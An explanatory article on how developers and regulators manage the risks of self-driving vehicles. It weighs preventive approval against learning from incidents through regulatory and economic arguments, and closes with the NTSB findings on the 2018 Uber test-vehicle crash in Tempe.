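# Proactive and reactive safety in the development of self-driving vehicles

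## Self-driving systems, risk, and the two ways of managing it

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck that travels through traffic with no human driver. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in several cities. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

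Self-driving vehicles can injure people, and developers and regulators have two broad ways of managing that risk. The proactive, or ex ante, approach is to look for dangers and remove them before the vehicles carry passengers. The reactive, or ex post, approach is to correct faults after an incident or the discovery of a defect.

### How the vehicle drives

Engineers and lawyers call the driving equipment an automated driving system, or ADS. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis under specified conditions. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination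 or the time of the trip.

Suppose a car is approaching a zebra crossing, and a woman on the pavement is walking towards the same crossing. In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe as a chain of separate modules, the car handles her like this:

1. Sensors gather measurements. Cameras record shapes and colours, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar tracks speed, even through heavy rain or fog.
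2. Localisation software compares the measurements with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is.
3. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects: a pedestrian, at this position, moving this fast.
4. Prediction software estimates where she will be over the next several seconds.
5. Planning software picks a path and a speed, in this case a gentle stop before the crossing.
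6. Control software converts the plan into commands to the brakes, steering and throttle.

An error early in the chain carries through to the end. If the perception software misses the woman, the planning software will, even when working properly, plan for an empty crossing. The connections between modules can also cause problems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers may tune a perception module to score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning, and that a planner may receive a simplified picture that has lost useful detail.

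Any of these steps can use a learned component, which is a neural network, software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers first combined hand-written rules with many small networks, for example one to spot pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Several companies have since moved to "end-to-end" learning, in which they train one system on the whole path from sensor data to driving. Tesla did so in 2024, when it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code in its Full Self-Driving software with a single network. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual training as two stages. The network first learns to copy human drivers, then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outcomes such as wider safety margins. The second stage often uses simulations of situations too rare or dangerous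 to stage on a road.

The label "end-to-end" covers many different designs. Guan and colleagues note that many of these systems still produce structured intermediate results, such as a map of occupied space, and differ from the older chain mainly because developers train all the parts towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's design lies somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that links sensing, prediction and planning but also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate layer, which also relies partly on AI, checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

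The choice of design affects how engineers can check the system. An engineer can read a hand-written rule about zebra crossings, but a learned planner has no such rule, so the engineer has to infer from tests how the car will behave. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told the news site Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) adds that the standards Waymo would like others to adopt also favour its head start, and that the question remains open. Nebot and Berrio Perez view end-to-end learning more favourably, and write that by 2024–2025 it had begun to outperform the modular chain on driving performance and comfort.

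### Driver assistance and the operational design domain

Many cars on sale that can steer and brake themselves have driver assistance rather than an ADS, so a human must supervise and remains responsible. The usual scale of driving automation, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from level 0 to level 5. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), shows how the human and the system divide the work. At levels 0 to 2, the human drives and monitors, even when a level 2 system handles both steering and speed. At level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a level 5 system would need none on any road in any conditions.

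The line between driver assistance and an ADS therefore falls between levels 2 and 3, and it depends on who is responsible, not on how much the car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can make an entire city trip without the driver touching the controls, but it is still driver assistance because the driver has to watch the road the whole time and step in when the system makes a mistake. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, states the rule for levels 0 to 2: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". The difference matters a great deal for safety engineering because a driverless car doesn't have a supervising human as an extra check against mistakes.

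No ADS on the road today works everywhere. Each system has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it was designed for, including places, weather, speeds, times of day and kinds of traffic. An ODD can be as wide as a city or as narrow as a car park. For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets a top speed of 30 km/h. Any claim that an ADS is safe applies only within its ODD.

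However, conditions can change during a trip, such as when fog comes down or the police close a road. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that safety must therefore include keeping to the ODD, since there is no human driver to notice when the car has left it. The common fallback is a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop in as safe a state as possible. But a stopped car can get in the way of others. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, some of which involved cars that had immobilised themselves. Nobody showed definitively that these incidents had injured anyone, but they delayed crews on their way to people who needed help.

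### Hazard, risk and unreasonable risk

A hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm in some traffic situation. In the zebra crossing example, the hazard is a car that fails to slow down for the crossing. On an empty street at night, this failure harms no one. When the woman is on the crossing, it becomes a hazardous event, which ends in harm if neither she nor the car avoids the collision. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pedestrian example to explain this sequence.

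Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The chain shows how to estimate the probability. Take some invented figures:

- the car fails to slow for a crossing once in 100,000 approaches;
- a pedestrian is on the crossing in one approach out of 20;
- in nine cases out of ten the pedestrian jumps back or emergency braking stops the car in time.

The probability of hitting someone is then 1/100,000 × 1/20 × 1/10, or one in 20 million approaches. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million such approaches a day would hit a pedestrian about every 20 days. Severity depends largely on speed, so slower approaches would lower the risk even if the number of collisions stayed the same.

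The multiplication is valid only if the failure is no more likely when a pedestrian is present than when the crossing is empty. If the software tends to fail when someone in dark clothing is crossing at night, the true probability is higher than the product, and an average over all approaches to the crossing will not show this.

If the developer makes the failure ten times rarer, the fleet will still hit someone about every 200 days. The risk that remains after the safety measures is called the residual risk, and in open traffic it never reaches zero. Developers cannot foresee every situation, and a car so cautious that it hardly moved would be useless. Nolte and colleagues warn that people misunderstand each other on this point, because "safe" tends to mean free of risk in everyday speech, while engineers use it to mean free of *unreasonable* risk.

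Different bodies use different criteria to judge whether a risk is unreasonable. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context. The EU regulation compares the overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 systems, uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. This is a harder test than the EU's because ordinary traffic includes tired and drunk drivers.

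The EU's definition concerns the overall level of risk, but Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA has not historically judged vehicles by their net risk. The agency looks for a specific behaviour or design flaw that it can connect to a pattern of harmful events, so it could find a safety defect in a fleet that crashes less often overall than human drivers do.

### Where the harm comes from

A brake sensor can fail or a computer can shut down, so that the vehicle no longer does what its designers intended. Engineers call protection against such failures functional safety, and they often use backup parts to provide it.

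In other cases, nothing has broken but the design is inadequate. One robotaxi in Koopman and Widen's collection ran into the back of a long articulated bus it was following. Its sensors had detected both halves of the bus, but its software tracked only the front half. The requirements themselves can also be wrong. In another case, engineers had programmed a driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The cars worked as intended, but this behavior broke traffic law and led to a recall. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such gaps in specification and performance.

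Misuse is a different kind of risk because the harm starts with what a person does. Examples include a driver who stops watching the road while using driver assistance and a person who stays inside a car that is meant to park itself empty. Designers can anticipate much of this misuse. For example, if a valet parking system does not allow occupants, the EU's 2026 rules require it to be designed to work only when no person or animal is in the car.

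### Proactive and reactive measures

Developers and regulators both try to prevent problems and respond to those that occur. Waymo (2026), announcing a new simulator, reports that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and practises complex situations long before it meets them on public roads. The company also uses an automatic reviewer to flag poor driving on real trips, and engineers use those events to retrain the software. The table gives one example of each approach for both groups.

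| | Proactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Waymo rehearses rare situations in simulation before its cars meet them on the road. | Waymo retrains its software on poor driving flagged during real trips. |
| **Regulator** | An EU approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety evidence before it approves a vehicle type. | NHTSA investigates a pattern of crashes and can require a recall. |

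Safety measures are called proactive or reactive according to what prompts them, so a reactive measure can still prevent harm. A recall that follows one crash, for example, is reactive but may well prevent many others.

Four legal arrangements come up again and again in this field.

- **Self-certification** is the US system, in which the manufacturer itself declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. Those standards consist largely of tests for conventional features of a car, so passing them shows little about how well an ADS drives.
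- **Type approval**, the European system, requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell or use it. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and the authority can refuse.
- A **recall** is the legal process by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and remedies it. For an ADS the remedy is often a software update.
- **Liability** law determines who pays when a vehicle injures someone or damages property. It applies after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent it.

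Most real regimes mix these elements. The US system requires less before sale, but manufacturers must still meet federal standards before they sell a car, and some states, including California, issue their own permits for driverless operation. The EU requires proof before approval and then requires manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. The first global rules for these systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, follow the same pattern. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor and report its performance after deployment. The drafts relied less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on audits of how a company manages safety and on its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a defined use). GlobalAutoRegs'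 *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this choice.

Hardly anyone proposes to skip either testing before deployment or correction afterwards. People disagree about how much a developer must show before deployment, and whom it must persuade. In the EU, it must persuade an approval authority. Under US federal law, it mostly has to persuade its own management, although NHTSA can step in later. People who want more proof in advance emphasize that recalls cannot undo injuries, while those who would deploy sooner argue that developers can learn some things only from real traffic.

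## The argument for prevention and the argument for learning from incidents

How much a developer should have to prove before its cars carry passengers depends on what prevention gains and what it costs. The argument for demanding a lot in advance has five premises:

1. Injuries are irreversible, and many fall on people who never agreed to take the risk.
2. One software defect is present in every vehicle of a fleet.
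3. Many hazards are foreseeable, and cheaper to remove during design than afterwards.
4. Incidents are a late and sparse signal of danger.
5. Correction gets harder once companies and regulators depend on a product that is already in use.

If all five premises hold, developers should find and remove hazards before deployment, and someone outside the company should probably check that they have. But some of the premises are weaker than others, and some also support the argument for learning from incidents.

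### Testing the premises

Death is irreversible, and compensation paid to a dead pedestrian's family does nothing for the pedestrian. A second argument for prevention, more open to dispute, is that a cyclist riding beside a robotaxi has not chosen the risk as its passenger has. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, objected in 2016 that companies were making guinea pigs of commuters. Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, replied that the public was already the guinea pig in an experiment with human drivers, who were then killing more than 35,000 Americans a year. Their colleagues Skorup and Huddleston (2019) submitted that reply to NHTSA again, attached to their own comments, *Safety Exemptions and the Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Vehicles*. The reply is fair, since no pedestrian consents to drunk drivers either,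 but it works only if the robotaxi replaces a worse driver. If the robotaxi is the worse driver, the cyclist bears an extra risk for a company's benefit without having agreed to it.

Unlike one human driver's dangerous habit, a software defect affects every car that runs the software, so it injures people more often as the fleet grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defect causes one serious injury in every 10 million miles and that each car drives 200 miles a day. A trial fleet of 100 cars would seriously injure someone about every 500 days, and a fleet of 5,000 cars about every ten days. If engineers took a month to find and fix the defect, the larger fleet would seriously injure about three more people in the meantime.

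Shared software also spreads fixes. American Action Forum's *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety* (2016), a comment to NHTSA from a centre-right think tank, notes that developers can compile what their cars have learned and send it out as a software package, so that each new car starts with the experience of all the earlier ones. Human drivers can't learn from a stranger's crash in this way. Whether sharing software does more harm or good therefore depends on how many cars are running when a fault first appears and how fast someone notices it. This is at least as good a reason to start with a small fleet as to test for longer. Developers also have reason to test updates, because a bad one can put a new fault into every car overnight.

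Engineers can foresee some hazards without waiting for a crash. They know that a car in a city will meet zebra crossings, ambulances and roadworks. A check against traffic law would have caught the rolling stops that engineers programmed into one driving system. It is less clear that anyone would have listed beforehand the failure of a robotaxi that tracked only the front half of an articulated bus, although such buses are ordinary and the failure looks obvious in hindsight. Thierer and Watney expect hard-to-foresee failures to become the usual pattern, because as automated cars eliminate routine crashes, the ones that remain will come from the rare situations that are most difficult to plan for.

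Correcting a hazard during design saves less money when the hazard is in software than when it is in hardware. A company has to bring in every car to move a badly placed sensor, but it can change a planning rule with a remote update, although it still has to test the update and may have to suspend its service while engineers work on it. Prevention also requires spending on precautions against hazards that would never have hurt anyone, whereas engineers who fix a fault after an incident know that the hazard was real.

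Incidents provide evidence only after something has gone wrong, and fatal ones are rare because even human drivers cause few deaths per mile. Thierer and Watney use an American rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. They also cite Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, which had covered 222 million miles by October 2016 with one death in the United States. They conclude that the technology was more than twice as safe as the average car, but acknowledge that the sample was too small to be reliable. At the average rate, one would expect about 2.5 deaths over that distance, and chance alone would produce one or none nearly 30 per cent of the time. The record was therefore compatible with Autopilot being no safer than the average car, even with humans supervising it.

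Minor events are much more common than deaths. A developer can learn from hard braking, near misses and traffic violations long before anyone dies, if these events have the same causes as serious ones. The premise that learning from incidents comes too late is therefore strong for a regulator that counts deaths, but weaker for a company that examines its own driving every day.

### Stamp's case for rules in advance

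The premise about dependence concerns institutions more than engineering. A company with customers, investors and a large fleet loses a great deal if it withdraws its cars, and a city that relies on those cars may be slow to demand their withdrawal. Helen Stamp's *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025) uses this concern to argue for ex ante regulation.

Stamp's main idea is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes under the influence of the companies it regulates. The agency may enforce its rules weakly, let the industry shape them, or repeal them. Drawing on studies of technology companies such as Uber and Google, Stamp lists three things that raise the risk: the company knows more than the agency, it disregards existing rules, and consumers want the product. She also describes "state capture", in which a government relies so heavily on a dominant industry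 that the industry's influence spreads to other parts of the state. She argues that when regulators or prosecutors act only after a death, this influence is already in place, and they often lack the expertise to question what the company says.

Stamp claims four advantages for regulation in advance, with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as her model:

- A company that cannot sell its product without approval has a strong commercial reason to meet the requirements.
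- Companies are more likely to comply with a system that aims at safety and innovation than with one that aims at blame.
- Capture is less likely when the law has settled everyone's responsibilities before an incident.
- Regulation in advance encourages governments to set up independent investigators with technical expertise.

Such a law creates the commercial incentive almost automatically, as long as the authority is willing to refuse. Stamp argues for the claim about compliance using general writing on responsible innovation, and does not compare how companies behave under the two kinds of regime.

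Stamp's claim about capture is better supported, because she had earlier studied how police and prosecutors in Arizona handled a death caused by an Uber test vehicle. But that is a single case of influence after an incident, and it does not show that an approval authority would have resisted the same company. An authority that reviews a manufacturer's safety evidence also knows less than the manufacturer does, and she notes that industries try to influence the drafting of rules. Requiring approval in advance may therefore change when capture happens without preventing it.

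Stamp's own example, Britain, gives weak support to her argument about investigators. Britain's law commissions recommended independent investigation of serious incidents, but the Act lets a government minister determine the inspectors' terms, and Stamp concedes that this weakened the recommendation. The United States, which relies much more on correction afterwards, already had an independent body of this kind, the National Transportation Safety Board. Independent investigation is valuable, but a country can have it without choosing a system of advance approval.

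Stamp tests her model by asking what would have happened if Arizona had had a similar Act before the Uber crash. She thinks Uber might have stayed away, postponed its tests until it had fixed the flaws, or applied for authorisation and hidden them. To address the last possibility, she relies on criminal penalties for false or missing safety information, which apply after the harm. She acknowledges that the model is not a complete solution and needs some ex post measures. Her thesis is plausible, particularly on who should have to produce the evidence, but nobody has yet shown that such a law makes robotaxis safer.

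### Anticipation and resilience

The best-known theory on the other side comes from the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who distinguished two strategies for dealing with risk. Anticipation tries "to predict and prevent potential dangers before damage is done", while resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". A robotaxi company practises anticipation when it analyses hazards before launch. It builds resilience when it keeps detailed logs, trains a team that can ground the fleet within minutes, and sets money aside for repairs and compensation.

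Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy. One reason is that anticipation works only if the planner correctly guesses which dangers will arrive, while general resources such as money, skill and good communications help against dangers that nobody predicted. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary from a free-market think tank, adds two arguments. People reduce risk over time by trial and error, so a demand for "trial without error" takes away their means of learning. And because richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor, an expensive safety rule can cause deaths elsewhere. Wildavsky held that such a rule should at least save more people than it kills.

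In a letter dated four days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, denied that the breakdown had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

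Wildavsky reasons at the level of society, which recovers from a single robotaxi crash even when someone dies in it. His theory therefore offers little to a cyclist who never agreed to the experiment. Even on his own terms, some robotaxi faults seem to call for anticipation. An update that disabled the brakes of several thousand moving cars would be far closer to his idea of a catastrophic error than one car's misjudgement of an odd junction.

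Advocates of learning from incidents add, correctly, that some hazards appear only in use. The American Action Forum, for example, describes road miles as the way developers search for safety. But a developer can expand use in stages, starting in real traffic with a trained human at the wheel, then running a few driverless cars in one district, and only later running thousands. Supervised driving will reveal a confusing junction, but it is less likely to reveal how people behave around a car with no driver. A passenger might leave a door open and walk off, or a pedestrian might step out because she trusts the car to stop. Some learning about these hazards has to come after deployment, but the developer can control how many people it exposes while it learns.

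### Delay and premature standards

Wildavsky's ideas entered the debate over self-driving cars in 2016, when NHTSA suggested that it might one day need the power to approve automated vehicles before sale. Thierer and Watney called this a "prior restraint" on innovation and urged the agency to make "Innovation Allowed" its default. They argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who want precautionary rules, and that NHTSA should watch the market for gross negligence and otherwise rely largely on companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity to keep vehicles safe.

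Thierer and Watney use what economists call error costs to argue that regulators should lean towards permission. A regulator can err by allowing a bad product or by blocking a good one. People can see the damage a bad product does and correct the mistake, but nobody sees the crashes that a blocked product would have prevented, so nothing prompts a correction.

The point about invisible losses is sound, and it is the strongest part of the permissive case. But the argument depends on people noticing the damage from a bad product, tracing it to the right cause and acting in time. This holds for a car that keeps hitting parked vehicles. It holds less well for a rare fault whose few victims look like ordinary road casualties, and the correction doesn't help people already injured in either case.

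The delay that approval would cause is also uncertain. Thierer and Watney cite aviation as a warning. Certifying an aircraft design typically takes three to five years, and certifying the Boeing 787 took eight years and some 200,000 hours of government staff time. American Action Forum also puts the time needed to bring a commercial aircraft to market at eight years, but attributes only one of them to flight testing and certification. If that is right, most of the eight years is development work that the manufacturer would have to do anyway. Thierer and Watney also note that between 1985 and 2016 production costs rose by 167 per cent for civilian aircraft and 43 per cent for cars, and they attribute at least part of the gap to certification. The comparison is weak evidence because it leaves out many other differences between the industries and does not account for how much certification may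 have improved safety.

Skorup and Huddleston cite their colleagues' estimate that a 10 per cent slower rollout of self-driving cars would lead to about 34,000 more deaths over three decades. However, the estimate comes from a model in which the cars are twice as safe as human drivers from the first day. If early cars are no safer than human drivers, delay in the early years causes few or no extra deaths.

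Another objection is that regulators may set the wrong standards. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed a proposed federal "vision test" for automated vehicles for this reason. NHTSA usually bases its rules on technical standards that industry bodies have already agreed, and at the time most of the relevant standards were still in development. The foundation cites experts who told RAND, a policy research organisation, that automated vehicles might have to make up 20 to 30 per cent of the fleet before there was enough data for the analysis that regulation requires.

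American vehicle law is a real example of the danger. By one count that Thierer and Watney quote, the existing federal standards contained 286 references to human drivers, and a fully self-driving vehicle would have violated more than a third of them. The people who wrote the standards had assumed that a vehicle would have a driver, so sensible rules about pedals and steering wheels later became obstacles to driverless cars.

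The figure of 20 to 30 per cent also supports the other side. In the United States it means tens of millions of vehicles, so a regulator that waited for such data would be writing its first detailed rules for a technology on which much of the country already depended. A middle course is to require convincing evidence of safety without dictating the design or the test, which is roughly what the new UN rules do with safety cases and audits. This addresses much of the complaint about premature standards but not the complaint about delay, because assembling and reviewing the evidence still takes time.

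### If nobody writes rules, who decides?

Both camps sometimes miss the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's point that automated vehicles will be regulated even if agencies don't act. If an agency declines to set safety requirements, judges and juries will decide, after a crash has hurt someone, how safe the vehicles should have been. Thierer and Watney welcome this because they think courts have generally adapted well to new products. The choice is therefore between deciding in advance, deciding afterwards and some mixture of the two.

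Economists use a simple model to compare regulating safety in advance with making companies liable for harm afterward. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm the accident would do. The best level of spending for society is the one that minimizes the total, *x* + *p(x)h*. A company that always pays in full for the harm it causes bears this total as its own expected cost, so it has reason to choose the right precautions even without regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published 1984) identified four conditions that determine when liability works and when regulation would do better.

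Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than the authorities do, because it lets them act on what they know. Robotaxi developers hold the software, driving logs and test results, which favours liability. The advantage shrinks when the developer does not understand a new failure either, or when the law requires it to share its evidence.

A company cannot lose more than it owns. A start-up with $2 million in assets might have a one-in-100 chance of causing a $50 million crash, a risk it could eliminate for $100,000. The expected harm is $500,000, so the precaution is worth buying. But the start-up can lose at most $2 million, so its own expected loss is only $20,000, and it saves money by doing nothing. This problem hardly affects Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, or Zoox, which belongs to Amazon. For small entrants, it is a reason for regulation,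 or at least for compulsory insurance. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to show that they can cover $5 million in damages, which a crash with several badly injured victims could exceed.

The threat of liability is weaker if injured people often fail to sue. After a collision, a robotaxi is easy to identify and its cameras have usually recorded the event, though the victim may need the company's own data to prove a defect. Other harms are much harder to pursue. If a stalled robotaxi holds up an ambulance and the patient dies, the family may never hear about the delay, let alone prove that it caused the death. If victims recover damages in only one such case out of four, courts would have to award four times the harm to preserve the company's incentive to prevent it. The difficulty of suing therefore favours regulation for obstruction of this kind.

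Courts do most of their work only after an accident, while a regulator has to examine every company, including those that would never have hurt anyone. Liability therefore costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare. There are few robotaxi companies to examine, which keeps the cost of regulation down, but their software changes constantly, and reviewing every release would be expensive. Auditing how a company decides on its releases would cost less, but the regulator would learn less from it.

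The conditions do not all favour the same side, and Shavell did not expect them to. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models regulators who lack knowledge and companies that escape part of their liability, and finds that combining liability and regulation is generally best. Human driving already works this way, with licences and speed limits in advance and lawsuits afterwards. For robotaxis, the case for rules in advance is strongest for small companies and for harms that rarely reach a court, and weakest for ordinary collisions caused by a rich company that knows its own system well.

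### A worked comparison

An invented example brings the costs together. A company is about to launch a robotaxi fleet. One engineer worries that passengers will open their doors into the path of cyclists. The company could add a rear-facing check that keeps the door shut until the way is clear, or it could launch without one and add it if cyclists get hurt. Assume the following:

- The check costs $1 million, now or later, and removes the hazard completely.
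- There is a 50 per cent chance that the hazard is real. The other possibility is that passengers look before they open the door, so the check would be unnecessary.
- If the hazard is real, it will seriously injure four cyclists in the first year, after which the company will notice the pattern and add the check.
- Each serious injury counts as a loss of $1 million.

Prevention costs $1 million whether or not the hazard is real. Waiting costs nothing if the hazard is imaginary and $5 million if it is real ($4 million in injuries and $1 million for the check). If there is a 50 per cent chance that the hazard is real, the expected cost of waiting is $2.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than the cost of prevention. Prevention has the lower expected cost as long as that chance exceeds 20 per cent.

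Now suppose the check also delays the launch, and the cars are otherwise safer than the human drivers they replace, by enough to prevent one serious injury a month. Each month of delay then adds $1 million to the cost of prevention.

| Delay to the launch | Cost of adding the check first | Expected cost of waiting for injuries | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $2.5 million | Add the check first |
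| One month | $2 million | $2.5 million | Add the check first |
| Two months | $3 million | $2.5 million | Launch and wait |

Prevention is the safer choice if it delays the launch by less than six weeks, and waiting is safer if the delay is longer. This result also depends on other assumptions. If the company would spot the pattern after three months instead of twelve, one cyclist would be injured instead of four, and waiting would be as safe as prevention even with no delay. If the cars were no safer than human drivers, a delay would not reduce safety, and prevention would be the safer choice however long it took. The company is least able to check this last assumption, about how the cars compare with human drivers, before launch.

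The sums also treat injuries as interchangeable, so that an injury to a cyclist is offset by saving a different person from injury. Someone who cares about consent will reject this. The company's own accounts would also differ from the table, because it would lose fares during a delay but would not pay for the injuries that human drivers went on causing.

The company could also launch on time but, until the check is ready, let passengers out only where there are no cyclists, such as in car parks and at kerbs away from cycle routes. This would narrow the operational design domain for two months but keep most of the benefit of an early launch, without using cyclists to test whether the engineer was right.

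## The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

Stamp's argument about regulatory capture draws on the death of Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own ADS hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. She died at the scene. This was the first fatal crash of a test vehicle controlled by an ADS still in development. The only person on board was the operator, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

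The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame, had the car's own recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the sequence of events to a tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. Herzberg was crossing from its left. The radar detected her about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop.

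| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None; the operator has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
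| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

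To predict where an object would go, the software combined the object's previous positions with a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded the previous positions whenever it changed an object's label. Each time, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no measurable movement. It predicted that she would stay where she was or, once a label had lasted a moment, that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist. Neither prediction put her in front of the Volvo. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

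The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

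### The design choices

Uber's software did not assign the goal of "crossing the road" to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian, and it never recognised Herzberg as one. The rule about previous positions also prevented it from using her steady progress across the road. Either weakness alone might have been tolerable, but together they left the software unable to predict her path.

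Uber built in the one-second delay before braking because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If a crash was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

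The delay probably mattered far less than the software's earlier failure to predict Herzberg's path correctly, which had already lasted more than four seconds. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 metres per second squared, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at once within those limits would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, instead of 39.

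The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

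That left the operator as the last safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person could have spotted Herzberg and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television at the wheel.

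### How Uber managed the risk

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing, because she had walked in front of an approaching car where signs prohibited crossing, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

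Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no background in safety management. The unit had a drug-testing policy but never tested the test vehicle's operator, even after the crash.

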